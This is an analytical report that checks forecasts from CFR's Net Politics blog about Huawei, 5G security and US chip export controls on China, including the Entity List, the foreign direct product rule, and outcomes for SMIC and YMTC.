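# The Net Politics blog on US-China technology rivalry, semiconductors and export controls

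## The blog, its authors and the tools of export control

Net Politics is the cyber and digital policy blog of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank that also publishes the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Adam Segal, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was its lead author from the start. He and other contributors covered the dispute between the United States and China over telecommunications equipment and semiconductors, the chips inside phones, cars and computers. They made many predictions about its outcome, and enough time has now passed to check several of them.

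Segal opened the blog on 21 October 2014, according to a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) listing. In its launch announcement, *New Blog, Net Politics, Decodes Internet Governance and Cybersecurity*, CFR promised coverage of Internet governance, cybersecurity, digital trade and privacy. Segal's first post, *Net Politics*, was mostly about who would govern the Internet and who would get access to its users' data. Segal described China there as a promoter of tight state control and referred readers to older posts on Asia Unbound, another CFR blog, for more on the country. By the end of 2018, in *Year in Review*, Segal was placing the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei at the centre of a "new cold war" over technology.

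It is unclear whether the blog is still active. On the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) front page for *Net Politics* as of December 2025, the last weekly news digest is dated 20 December 2024, and only six posts followed in the next twelve months. The newest item known to carry the blog's label is *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2 December 2025), a piece on military uses of AI. Segal has continued to write for CFR. A CFR listing includes his piece on Chinese cyber threats from 18 September 2026, but under the heading "Expert Take" and without the blog's name.

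Segal holds CFR's Ira A. Lipman Chair in Emerging Technologies and National Security and directs its *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*. The profile accompanying Huang's interview, *Adam Segal on the Technology Cold War* (2020), lists a doctorate in government from Cornell, work as an arms control analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and books on Chinese high-technology firms (2003), American innovation (2011) and conflict in cyberspace (2016). Segal said at a *CFR Master Class* that the dissertation was about the scientists and professors who left secure state jobs in the 1980s and 1990s to found China's first technology companies. Segal therefore came to the chip dispute through China's innovation system, and the posts are generally stronger on Beijing's aims than on the capabilities of particular machines. Segal also helped lead work on the Biden administration's international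 cyberspace and digital policy strategy, a connection that is relevant when a post assesses that administration.

The posts carry a notice that they give the views of fellows and staff and that CFR "takes no institutional positions". Authors sometimes add their own disclaimers, as Michael Horowitz did in *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy and Export Controls* (2025) to distance the post from the US Department of Defense.

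### Reviews, digests and guest posts

Three formats matter for the technology dispute, and they differ in how much of an author's own judgement they contain.

The annual reviews contain the most forecasts. Segal wrote the reviews for 2018 and 2019, each a short essay on the year's events that ends with a look ahead. Lauren Dudley, then a research associate for Asia studies at CFR, wrote *2020 in Review* (2021), so a score for Segal should leave out its forecasts.

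The weekly digest, "Cyber Week in Review", also appeared under Segal's byline, but much of it summarizes other people's reporting, including many of its numbers. An early example, from 14 December 2018, has four numbered news items with a little joking commentary ("We have run out of Huawei puns"). In the digest of 14 October 2022, Segal wrote that "experts" had estimated that growth at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would halve in 2023. He did not name them or indicate whether he agreed, so any error in the estimate would be primarily theirs. The same item also includes a prediction of the digest's own, that the new US rules would probably force the memory maker YMTC to stop producing its most advanced chips. Digests were also written quickly, and the one of 7 October 2022 has "AMV" where the chip designer AMD must be meant, which is a reason to check any figure in a digest against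 a second source.

Guest posts are signed arguments, often on a narrower subject, such as Huawei's research ties with Russia or China's exports of digital infrastructure. A "guest" could work at CFR. Lorand Laskai was a research associate there when he published *Why Does Everyone Hate Made in China 2025?*, on Beijing's plan for high-technology industry, under the byline "Guest Blogger for Net Politics". CFR listed Dudley's review under the same byline, but it listed regular contributors such as Robert Knake and David Fidler by name. A guest post is good evidence of what its writer thought and of what the blog's editors found worth printing, but it is no evidence of Segal's opinion.

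This report discusses only the *Net Politics* posts that could be found, a small part of the 1,207 items in the Council on Foreign Relations' archive index for the blog in June 2026. A forecast that seems absent from the blog may be in a post outside this sample.

A second difficulty is that CFR's redesigned website often drops the blog's name from older posts. A surviving "from Net Politics" label, the guest byline or an entry in an archive index can still tie a post to the blog. CFR's index for autumn 2020, for example, includes two of the posts on Huawei and Russia. The page for Segal's review of 2018 no longer shows the label or the date. A CFR list of articles on 5G dates the review to 26 December 2018, and the evidence that it belongs to Net Politics is that it is part of a yearly series in which Dudley's instalment still has the label.

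### How a chip is made, and who can stop it

A chip starts as a design. Engineers at a company such as Apple or Nvidia decide what the circuit must do, then use specialised software to lay out its billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and check the layout before manufacturing. American firms supply most of that software.

Most leading chip design companies own no factory. They send the finished layout to a contract manufacturer, or foundry, which makes the chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. One machine deposits a film of material on the wafer, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching tool removes the material the pattern leaves exposed. The foundry repeats this cycle layer by layer, using inspection tools to check for defects in between. Deposition, lithography and etching tools are all chipmaking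 equipment. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named with a figure in nanometres. A 7-nanometre chip comes from a more advanced generation than a 14-nanometre one, although the figure no longer measures any particular part of the circuit.

Packaging is the last step. The manufacturer or a specialist firm cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them, and mounts each on a base with electrical connections and a protective casing. For AI processors, this step has itself become demanding because the processor must be mounted right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running.

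No country does all of this alone, and some stages have very few suppliers worldwide. These stages are chokepoints because the governments with authority over the suppliers can deny others access. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the position as of late 2022. The United States had design software and some types of chipmaking equipment that had no foreign alternative. The Netherlands had ASML, maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light. The industry had assumed that nobody could make 7-nanometre chips without these machines. Taiwan and South Korea had the leading factories, and Japanese and other European firms were important sources of equipment and materials.

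Taiwan's position is the most concentrated. Apple and Nvidia have no viable alternative to the Taiwanese foundry TSMC for phone processors and AI chips at the performance they need, according to Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics*. But TSMC also faces chokepoints upstream. CSIS pointed out that Taiwan and South Korea never built a full set of equipment and materials suppliers of their own and instead bought from abroad. Foreign suppliers keep staff inside the chip factories to maintain the machines.

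In 2022, China was behind at almost every advanced stage of chip production, but strong in the older kinds of chips used in cars, household electronics and many weapons. CSIS cited a 2021 Boston Consulting Group estimate that building a self-sufficient supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion.

### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

Washington has two main legal tools for exerting pressure through these chokepoints. The simpler is the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains. In *Year in Review 2019*, Segal described it as a list of firms to which American companies "may not sell without government approval". Commerce revised the criteria for listing, found at 15 CFR 744.11 in the federal export regulations, in October 2022, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase and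 Manufacture High-End Chips*. Commerce can also list organizations on non-military grounds. In October 2019 it listed 28 Chinese companies and government bodies, including the AI firms SenseTime and Megvii, for their part in repression and surveillance in Xinjiang.

A listing imposes a licence requirement, which is weaker than a ban. A seller can apply for a licence, and officials can approve the sale, refuse it, or announce beforehand that they will normally refuse (a "presumption of denial"). They can also postpone the requirement, as they did twice with Huawei in 2019. Two companies on the same list may therefore face very different restrictions, and the date of a listing shows little about how much trade stopped.

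The Entity List also has a geographical gap. Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a phone processor and pays a foundry in Taiwan to manufacture it. The chip has no American parts and goes from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States. If Commerce puts the Shenzhen company on the list, American firms will need licences to sell to it, but the foundry can apparently keep supplying it because it exports nothing from the United States.

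The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by applying US export controls to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant that relies on equipment made with either. The Taiwanese foundry etches and inspects its wafers with American machines, so its chip falls under the rule and the foundry needs a licence from Washington before shipping to Shenzhen. It has strong reasons to comply because it could face legal penalties and it depends on American suppliers for new machines, spare parts and repairs.

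Commerce can apply the rule to a named buyer, or to a type of product and its destination. It took the first approach in 2020, when it stopped foreign foundries from using American technology to make chips Huawei had designed. It took the second in October 2022, when it covered advanced computing chips bound for China, whoever the buyer was. A named buyer can try to avoid the rule by working through companies that are not on the list. This is harder when the rule covers a type of product, but that approach needs a technical threshold, and designers can try to build chips that fall just under it.

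Both versions depend on the rest of the world needing American tools, and applying them gives customers a reason to reduce that need. Some American companies told CSIS that foreign manufacturers might "design out" US technology if compliance became too hard. US officials conceded in 2022 that unilateral controls would become less effective over time unless other countries joined in. Enforcement is also a weak point, because the government relied heavily on the industry's own reports of who was buying what.

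### What counts as a forecast

Here, a forecast is a statement about a future event or trend that later evidence can support or contradict. Many sentences in the posts look like forecasts but are not. In 2014, Segal warned that states or criminals "may be able to shut down power" networks. If that never happened, the warning was not necessarily wrong, because the danger may still have been real or people may have acted in time to prevent it. At the end of 2018, Segal wrote that Washington's challenge was to support innovation at home and agree on 5G security with its allies. This was a recommendation, so it can be judged by whether it was good advice or whether anybody took it, but not by whether it came true.

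Checking a forecast starts with its exact wording. In the digest on SMIC, "growth halved" could refer to revenue or output, and the digest gives no starting figure, so two careful readers could reach opposite verdicts from the same company accounts. Some forecasts also have to be judged in parts. In the review of 2019, Segal suggested that Huawei could deepen its ties in Eastern and Central Europe while losing Western Europe, and either might happen without the other.

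The forecasts also differ in how heavily they are hedged. Segal wrote in 2018 that the outcome of the contest "may be two distinct technology systems", which rules out almost nothing, so he deserves little credit or blame for it whatever happens. Dudley made a stronger claim when he wrote that the Biden administration was "unlikely" to lift the export controls on Huawei. Segal's statement that "2020 will see continued restrictions on the flow of technology" had a deadline and no hedge, and it was right. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on Huawei that May, and in August President Trump signed orders against the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. But restrictions had been mounting for two years, so predicting more of them took less foresight than predicting a reversal would have.

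A forecast without a date can stay open indefinitely, so this report gives undated forecasts a provisional verdict as of December 2026. Where the author gave a year, the verdict depends on what had happened by the end of that year, even if the predicted event came later. Segal often forecast "eventual" outcomes, which can be judged only as on course or off course.

The last check is whether the policy caused the predicted result, since many of the forecasts are about a policy's effects and the same result can have other causes. If SMIC's growth did slow in 2023, a worldwide slump in demand for chips could have slowed it even without export controls. The same problem affects the digest of 7 October 2022, where Segal attributed a fall of nearly 30 per cent in Huawei's revenue to the foreign direct product rule alone. Crediting the policy requires more specific evidence, such as a product the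 company stopped selling because it could no longer get the chip, or a comparison with similar firms that the rule did not affect.

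## Huawei and 5G: the security case, the sanctions and the results

Huawei became a foreign policy problem because, besides selling phones, it makes the base stations and switching equipment that carry mobile traffic. In 2018, as operators prepared to build 5G networks, American officials were urging allies to keep the company out. The debate mixed three claims, that Huawei's equipment was a security risk, that China was winning a "race" for 5G, and that the United States could cripple the company by cutting off its chips. Each could be true without the others. A commercially weak supplier could still be dangerous, for example, and a government might want to block a rival whose products are safe.

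### The security case

In the review of 2018, Segal expected 5G to link automated vehicles and household devices as well as phones, and to bring new vulnerabilities. American officials warned that the risks of letting Huawei build such networks were unmanageable, but Segal wrote that they had "never publicly provided evidence" of tampering or of backdoors (hidden ways into the equipment).

That gap weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because a supplier could be a risk even without a backdoor if it kept some access to the network through updates and repairs and a government could compel it to use that access. Inspecting the equipment at installation gives little protection against a later update. European governments were moving towards this view by the end of 2019. In the review of that year, Segal reported that EU members had agreed to consider both a supplier's technology and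 the legal and political system in its home country. British intelligence officials had a separate complaint about weaknesses in Huawei's software, which other attackers could exploit even if the company were entirely loyal to its customers.

Some versions of the security case claim much more. *China Is Still Winning the Battle for 5G—and 6G*, published in CFR's journal Foreign Affairs rather than on the blog, recounts how Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the Chinese leader Jiang Zemin in 1994 that switching equipment was a matter of national security. According to the essay, by 2012 Huawei equipment in rural America covered the bases that house US nuclear weapons and "effectively" gave Beijing constant surveillance of them. The equipment's location is a good reason to worry, but it does not show that anyone in Beijing collected any information.

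Operators that use the equipment object to judging it by its origin. Magenta Telekom, an Austrian operator, told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that regulators should rely on clear security requirements, effective controls and objective certification (*Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines*, 2026). The company added that Austria's regulator had approved the components in its network. Certification is a reasonable answer to the complaint about bad software, but a weaker one to the worry about state pressure, because inspectors cannot test for an order that Beijing has yet to give.

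Washington was also asking its allies to pay more, because Chinese suppliers, Segal wrote, often charged 20 to 30 per cent less than their competitors. Australia effectively banned Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, and New Zealand turned down one operator's plan to use Huawei that November. Poorer countries were harder to persuade. Australia kept Huawei out of a submarine cable to the Solomon Islands by paying for most of the cable, but Papua New Guinea refused to abandon a Huawei cable that was more than half finished.

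### The "race" for 5G

At the end of 2018, Segal wrote that the race for 5G was "far from over". By the autumn of 2019 he had changed his mind about the race metaphor, which he described in *China Is Moving Quickly on 5G* as politically useful but "misplaced".

Segal accepted most of the facts behind the idea of a 5G race. China had just announced the start of commercial 5G service and planned to go from 80,000 base stations to 130,000 by the end of the year. The United States had no company that competed with Huawei in making them. But Segal objected that 5G consists of many components, so it is often unclear who is ahead or what being ahead would mean. He also thought that racing could waste investment or slow the spread of 5G worldwide. The number of base stations shows how fast China was building, but it is little help in predicting who would earn money from the finished networks.

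Segal thought American companies could dominate the applications and services that run over 5G, as they had with 4G, if Washington released more radio spectrum, including frequencies held by the Defense Department, and paid for university research centres. He also wanted more work on the software linking devices to towers, and noted that US officials were planning to invest in open radio access networks, an approach to the same part of the system.

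In the post's one real forecast, Segal wrote that the United States would have to expect to operate on "dirty networks", those containing equipment it did not trust, because the campaign against Huawei had apparently had little success. The state of European networks in 2026 is a good test of this forecast.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay still described the rivalry as a race to be won and extended the race to 6G. It said that American companies led the world through 4G but grew complacent while Beijing poured money into Huawei. That may explain Huawei's strength in equipment, but it does not answer Segal's point that a country can buy its base stations abroad and still lead in what runs on them.

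### The Clean Network and Knake's objection

In August 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced an expanded "Clean Network" programme, which aimed to keep Chinese suppliers out of the networks of the United States and its allies. It also covered international telephone carriers and undersea cables. According to CFR's *Clean Network Program Digital Age Echoes Long Telegram*, the administration believed that much of the strategic threat came from China's use of cyber capabilities for political oppression, military assertiveness and diplomatic coercion.

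In *What's Wrong With the Clean Network Initiative?*, a Net Politics post of 30 September 2020, Knake agreed that allies should keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. But Knake objected that the Clean Network programme was designed so that China could not join on any terms, which gave it no reason to change its behaviour. Knake also disliked the word "clean", which resembled the language Beijing uses to justify censorship, and judged the programme "more rhetorical than real" at that stage.

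The alternative was a "digital trade zone" whose members would promise not to censor traffic, accept shared privacy protections and cooperate against cybercrime. In return, they would trade data freely and buy hardware and software from one another. China could join if it met the same conditions. Knake admitted that China was unlikely to make those promises, let alone keep them, but hoped the zone would eventually become too large a market for China to ignore.

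The proposal gives Beijing an incentive that the Clean Network lacked, but it has the same security problem, because inspectors who cannot rule out a future malicious update cannot easily confirm a promise never to send one. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected to the Clean Network on more commercial grounds in *Clean Network Initiative Risks Undermining US Digital Trade* (2020). It accepted the parts on carriers and cables as potentially reasonable but saw in others the kind of protectionism that the United States had traditionally opposed.

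### How Washington cut off the chips

According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the US originally said it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 because the company had sold technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions and obstructed the investigation. The Commerce Department listed Huawei and 68 affiliates. Google and the memory maker Micron stopped doing business with Huawei even though the department twice postponed the restrictions.

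The listing left two ways around it. Intel, Qualcomm and other American companies could keep selling Huawei many advanced chips because they made them outside the United States and the rules at the time did not cover them. Huawei's own design company, HiSilicon, could also use American software to design replacements and have foreign foundries manufacture them on American machines. People in the industry told CSIS that US chip companies lost sales because of this second route, as Huawei replaced their products with its own designs.

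In May 2020 the Commerce Department applied the foreign direct product rule to chips designed by Huawei, including those from its subsidiary HiSilicon, to stop foreign manufacturers from making them for the company. The obvious target was TSMC, which had manufactured Huawei's phone processors. But Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed and made abroad, and it bought enormous quantities of them.

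Commerce closed that route in August by extending the rule to all chips made with US technology and sold to Huawei, regardless of who designed them. Suppliers could still apply for licences. CSIS cites a Reuters count of 113 licences, worth $61 billion, that Commerce approved for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. A licence only permits a sale, so actual shipments may have been much smaller.

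### Huawei after the cut-off

In a review of 2020 published on 12 January 2021, in the middle of those six months, Dudley wrote that the Biden administration was unlikely to lift the controls on Huawei, "raising questions about how Huawei will be able to operate" once its chip stockpile ran out in early spring. Dudley was right about the Biden administration, which neither reversed nor weakened any of the semiconductor restrictions it inherited.

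Dudley's claim about the stockpile was probably wrong for the company as a whole. Huawei held many kinds of chips, and a phone maker selling hundreds of millions of handsets uses them far faster than a maker of base stations. Huawei sold Honor, which had most of its consumer smartphone business, and later sold its Intel-based server business. CSIS found that these sales let it save the stockpile for network equipment and its most expensive phones. Some kinds of chip may well have run out that spring, but Dudley treated the stockpile as one quantity with one end date, while Huawei rationed it.

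The damage was still severe. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 per cent between 2020 and 2021. Early in 2023 the company told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019. Huawei had largely lost its 5G phone business because it could not get the chips. Segal's digest of October 2022 blamed the export rule for the fall in revenue but lacked this kind of specific evidence. Part of the decline came from the sale of Honor, whose phones no longer counted as Huawei's. The sanctions caused that sale, but Honor continued to trade.

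On 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro. HiSilicon designed its processor, which had a 5G modem on the same chip, and the Chinese foundry SMIC made it on a 7-nanometre process. Chinese state media declared that American "extreme suppression" had failed. Huawei could again sell 5G handsets without TSMC, but it had lost years, since it was already selling phones with 7-nanometre TSMC processors in late 2018. The Mate 60 Pro also used foreign memory chips, made by SK Hynix of South Korea, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei and was investigating how Huawei got them.

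Huawei then raised its 2023 sales forecast to about 40 million phones, and analysts close to its suppliers said it expected to sell 60 million in 2024, which would still have been a quarter of its 2019 sales. By 2025, assessments of the company as a whole were more favourable. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison with Western export controls on the Soviet Union, quotes earlier descriptions of the sanctions as a "lethal blow" that had left Huawei "crippled" or "decimated". It concludes that the firm "adapted and roared back, arguably stronger", through its own research, a wider range of products and an operating system to compete with Google's and Apple's.

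The prediction that losing its chips would cripple Huawei proved true of its phone business for roughly three years, but not of the company as a whole. CSIS distinguishes between evidence that export controls missed some of their aims and evidence that they were strategically useless, and the Mate 60 Pro shows only that they missed some aims. Without the controls, Huawei would presumably have kept buying better chips from TSMC.

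### The turn to Russia

Between October and December 2020, Dudley also wrote a three-part guest series on one way Huawei was trying to survive. *Part One* began with software. US restrictions had deprived Huawei's new devices of the usual version of Android and Google's apps, when consumer products brought in more than half of the company's revenue. Huawei considered a Russian operating system, Aurora, before settling on its own, HarmonyOS, which engineers at its Russian laboratories helped to develop. It also negotiated with the Russian search company Yandex for apps to replace Google's. Huawei's sales in Russia had grown by an average of 51 per cent a year since 2014, and Dudley thought further growth there might offset some losses elsewhere.

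Research was the larger part of the plan. In *Part Two*, Dudley reported that Huawei had promised to triple its Russian research staff and train 50,000 specialists, while American universities were cutting their ties with the company. Huawei was also supplying 5G equipment to the operator MTS. Dudley wrote that Huawei had cut research funding in Australia by more than $100 billion and paid $40 to 50 billion for the patents of a Russian facial recognition start-up. Both figures must be in millions, because Ren had put the revenue lost to US restrictions worldwide at $30 billion over two years.

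Dudley concluded in *Part Three* that Huawei's role in Russia was "most likely to deepen, at least for the near future", but saw a risk that Huawei might fail to share technology as promised, or steal Russian inventions. The Russian invasion of Ukraine then interrupted the business. In April 2022 Huawei cancelled its outstanding Russian orders and furloughed its staff there, according to Russian Life's *Huawei Slinks Out* (2022), which put Huawei's share of the country's networking equipment at about a third.

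Huawei's research in Russia held up better than its sales there. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei is Still Operating and Hiring in Russia* relayed a report that the company had increased the staff of its Russian research institute by two-thirds since the pandemic and was spending about $1 billion a year in the country. Dudley was therefore right about the scientific partnership, but his view of the commercial one held for about sixteen months.

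### Western Europe, Poland and the rules in 2026

Segal made his most specific forecast about Huawei in the review of 2019, when almost every EU country had an operator using the company's equipment. He wrote that Huawei could end up "slowly being squeezed out of Western Europe" while growing closer to countries further east, such as Poland, that lacked a firm security relationship with Washington.

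Britain moved against Huawei first and fastest. In January 2020 it gave the company a limited role in its 5G network. After the American rule change in May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that Huawei might have to fall back on technology it could not trust. Dudley reported that Boris Johnson's government then banned new purchases and ordered operators to remove all Huawei network equipment by the end of 2027. This fits Segal's forecast, but he had based it on European debates about trust and on Norwegian and German moves away from Huawei. In Britain, the American sanctions created the security risk that led to the ban.

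Germany has been much slower. dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of German press reports, describes the agreement the interior ministry reached with the three main operators in July 2024. The operators must remove equipment made by Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE from the core, the central part of the 5G network, by the end of 2026, and replace critical functions in the management systems by the end of 2029. The agreement largely spared the base stations, by far the biggest part of the network. In November 2026 the regulator was planning to classify all base station functions as critical, which would allow the ministry to ban Chinese equipment from them. Every operator had called the plan disproportionate. The parts of a Huawei base station do not always work with other manufacturers' parts (Semlali, *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions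 visant les équipements chinois*, 2026), so a partial ban could mean replacing whole sites.

Spain, by contrast, has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks. El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026) describes Spain and Germany as the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers. Seven years later, Segal seems to have been right to include "slowly" in the forecast, since Huawei is losing Western Europe but is still far from being shut out.

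The eastern half of the forecast soon fared badly. In September 2020 the Czech Republic kept Huawei out of its 5G tenders because it lacked the necessary security clearance, and Romania came to a similar conclusion a few weeks later. Dudley credited American lobbying for the Clean Network. Poland was a strange example from the start, because it has belonged to NATO since 1999 and is among Washington's closer military partners in Europe. Naming it may have been a slip; otherwise, Segal misjudged the security ties on which his forecast depended.

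The EU is still arguing about a common rule. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let it designate whole countries as sources of digital risk. Suppliers tied to those countries could then be excluded from essential infrastructure. The draft gave operators 36 months to phase out high-risk suppliers, but member states wanted a more flexible deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Around the end of November the governments dropped the country designation because they feared Chinese retaliation, according to Politico reporting cited in Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026). The revised approach keeps the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies, which could still include Huawei.

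Cost is the operators' main argument for delay. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026) reports an estimate of up to $46 billion for removing Chinese equipment across the EU, about three times the Commission's figure. The estimate comes from the research arm of GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, which has an interest in a high number. But even the smaller estimates are large. Drei, another Austrian operator, told Xinhua that replacing equipment at its several thousand sites would cost several hundred million euros and take years.

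Segal's forecast of "dirty networks" has held up in much of Europe. Austrian, German and Spanish mobile networks still used Chinese equipment in the autumn of 2026, seven years after he told Americans to expect this.

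## Chip export controls since October 2022: expected and actual effects

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended the method tried in the sanctions on Huawei from one company to all of China, with rules intended to stop the country from buying or making the chips needed for advanced AI. The aim had also changed. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States now needed as large a lead as possible. McGuire, a CFR fellow who had helped develop export controls in government, quotes these remarks in the congressional testimony *Protecting the Foundation* (2025).

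### What the rules restricted

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the 2022 rules restricted both finished chips and the means of making them. Sellers needed a licence, with a presumption of denial, for any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Because of the data-exchange threshold, the rules covered processors designed to work together in AI data centres and supercomputers but not those for games consoles. Foundries anywhere in the world could no longer make such chips for Chinese designers.

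American toolmakers could also no longer sell China equipment for making processors at about 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or storage memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers. Chinese factories already making such chips, including some of SMIC's and YMTC's, could not buy many older American tools either. American citizens, residents and companies had to stop servicing the machines in those factories, and US suppliers could not sell parts to Chinese firms trying to build their own chipmaking equipment.

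The threshold for AI chips was easy to design around. A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia could sell China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. The blog's digest of 20 October 2023, by then under the byline of CFR's Kat Duffy, reported that new rules would cover both chips. Commerce dropped the test of link speed and set limits on a chip's total processing performance and on its performance relative to its size. The digest of 17 November reported that Nvidia was already testing three more chips designed to comply with the new rules.

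Tobias Feakin, Australia's former ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology, described the next package in *Silicon Showdown* (2024), a Net Politics guest post. In December 2024 Commerce targeted 140 Chinese companies and restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three kinds of software, and high-bandwidth memory. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools, because overseas subsidiaries of American and allied firms had been selling to Chinese factories that their parent companies could not supply. Nearly every such tool contains a chip made with American technology, so the rule could cover almost all of them. But Commerce exempted 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, home to the most important toolmakers outside the United States.

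### How far the allies joined in

In January 2021 Dudley expected the Biden administration to keep the controls on Huawei and to work with allies on new export controls, investment restrictions and technical standards, as part of a "united front" on Chinese technology. The allies did cooperate on chipmaking equipment. Washington acted alone in October 2022, but the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that it needed help from Japan and the Netherlands, and both introduced their own controls in 2023. This cooperation had begun under the Trump administration, which persuaded the Dutch in 2019 to withhold ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines from China.

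"United front" overstates the result. According to McGuire, the allies' lists of tools that nobody in China may buy match the American list, but the allies let advanced Chinese factories buy many other tools, largely let their own companies keep servicing machines there, and barely restrict parts for Chinese toolmakers. All the lists, including Washington's, omit some deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. Only Dutch and Japanese companies make these machines, and China bought 90 of them from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

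American firms lost sales to foreign competitors. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms were barred from supplying, while their total revenue from China grew by half.

### The forecasts for YMTC and SMIC

After news that the American toolmakers Lam Research and KLA had suspended work with YMTC, Segal predicted in his digest of 14 October 2022 that the company would probably have to stop making its most advanced memory chips. This was plausible because chip factories depend heavily on their suppliers' engineers. CSIS also thought that YMTC's and SMIC's best production lines might have to slow down or halt.

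The forecast was wrong. YMTC's most advanced product at the time was a storage chip with 232 layers. TechInsights, a firm that takes electronics apart to identify their components, found that chip in drives on sale in late 2022 and again in 2023. In early 2025 it found a successor with about 270 layers. According to McGuire's testimony, YMTC was also one of the thirty largest customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. Those purchases do not measure its output, and some came before the controls, but a company closing its best production lines would have little use for so much equipment.

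The controls still hurt YMTC. Feakin wrote that the company laid off a tenth of its workforce after the controls forced Apple to drop it as a supplier. The digest seems to have been wrong to treat the loss of American support as decisive. CSIS had noticed at the time that Chinese companies were buying far more equipment than they needed because they expected tighter controls.

The digest's other forecast was an estimate by unnamed experts that SMIC's growth would halve in 2023. The company reported revenue of about $5.4 billion in 2021, up 39 per cent, and $7.3 billion in 2022, up 34 per cent. Halving the 2022 growth rate to 17 per cent would have brought 2023 revenue to about $8.5 billion. Revenue instead fell 13 per cent, to $6.3 billion.

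SMIC therefore did much worse than the experts expected, but probably not because of the controls. Their estimate had the right direction, but mostly for the wrong reason. Customers around the world had overstocked during the pandemic shortages and were cutting their orders. TSMC's revenue in dollars fell by about 9 per cent in 2023. At UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that, like SMIC, mostly makes older kinds of chips, revenue fell by about 20 per cent in local currency. SMIC's decline was between the two. The restrictions may have cost it advanced orders while Chinese customers moved other work to it, but we cannot separate those effects using total revenue. SMIC's revenue then grew by 27 per cent in 2024, to $8 billion, and exceeded $9 billion in 2025.

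### Feakin on China's lag and the move to new places

Feakin's post argues more broadly that controls on foreign equipment had slowed China's progress because the country still depended on that equipment, despite more than $150 billion of government investment since 2014. Feakin judged China "likely to remain five to ten years behind" in cutting-edge manufacturing and argued that the same controls, along with American subsidies, were pushing companies to build elsewhere. These changes gave the United States a rare chance to outpace China in AI, quantum computing and defence, Feakin argued, but it could still waste that chance through complacency.

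The dependence is well established. McGuire cites an assessment that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. The estimate of the lag has also held up so far, although five to ten years is a wide range. Huawei released its first phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC almost five years after its first with a 7-nanometre chip made by TSMC. According to McGuire, China still could not make anything better than 7 nanometres at scale by late 2025, seven years after TSMC reached that level. In December 2025, TechInsights found that SMIC had improved on its 7-nanometre process but still fell short of its competitors' 5-nanometre chips. Feakin gave no end date for the forecast, so it cannot yet be fully judged.

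Feakin's account of relocation is weaker, mainly because it attributes the moves to the controls. Feakin cites TSMC's factories in Arizona and Japan and Samsung's $17 billion plant in Texas, but the companies announced the Arizona project in 2020 and the first Japanese factory and the Texas plant in 2021, before the October 2022 controls. Subsidies, customers' worries about Taiwan and the pandemic shortages better explain the original decisions, though the controls may have encouraged later expansion. India's three planned plants, worth $15 billion, are more recent, but Feakin describes them as making 28-nanometre chips, which are far from the cutting edge.

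The projection that the United States would have 28 per cent of advanced manufacturing by 2032 matches one that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body, published with Boston Consulting Group in 2024. It refers to capacity for processors below 10 nanometres, of which the country had practically none in 2022, and can't be tested until 2032. Production of older kinds of chips is shifting towards China, which made 34 per cent of them in 2023 and accounted for almost 60 per cent of the factories for them that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025, according to figures that McGuire cites.

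### How large the gap is

"Five to ten years behind" refers to manufacturing technology. The gap looks quite different when measured by the number of chips China makes, its computing power, or the quality of its AI models.

China has fallen further behind in process nodes. Its best factories were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and, by McGuire's estimate, three in 2025. For chips that China can make in whatever quantity it wants, the gap was five generations. The two 2025 figures differ because of how SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how SMIC uses deep ultraviolet machines and splits each fine pattern into several simpler exposures. TSMC had used the same technique for its early 7-nanometre production. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error, which tends to reduce the yield, the share of chips that work.

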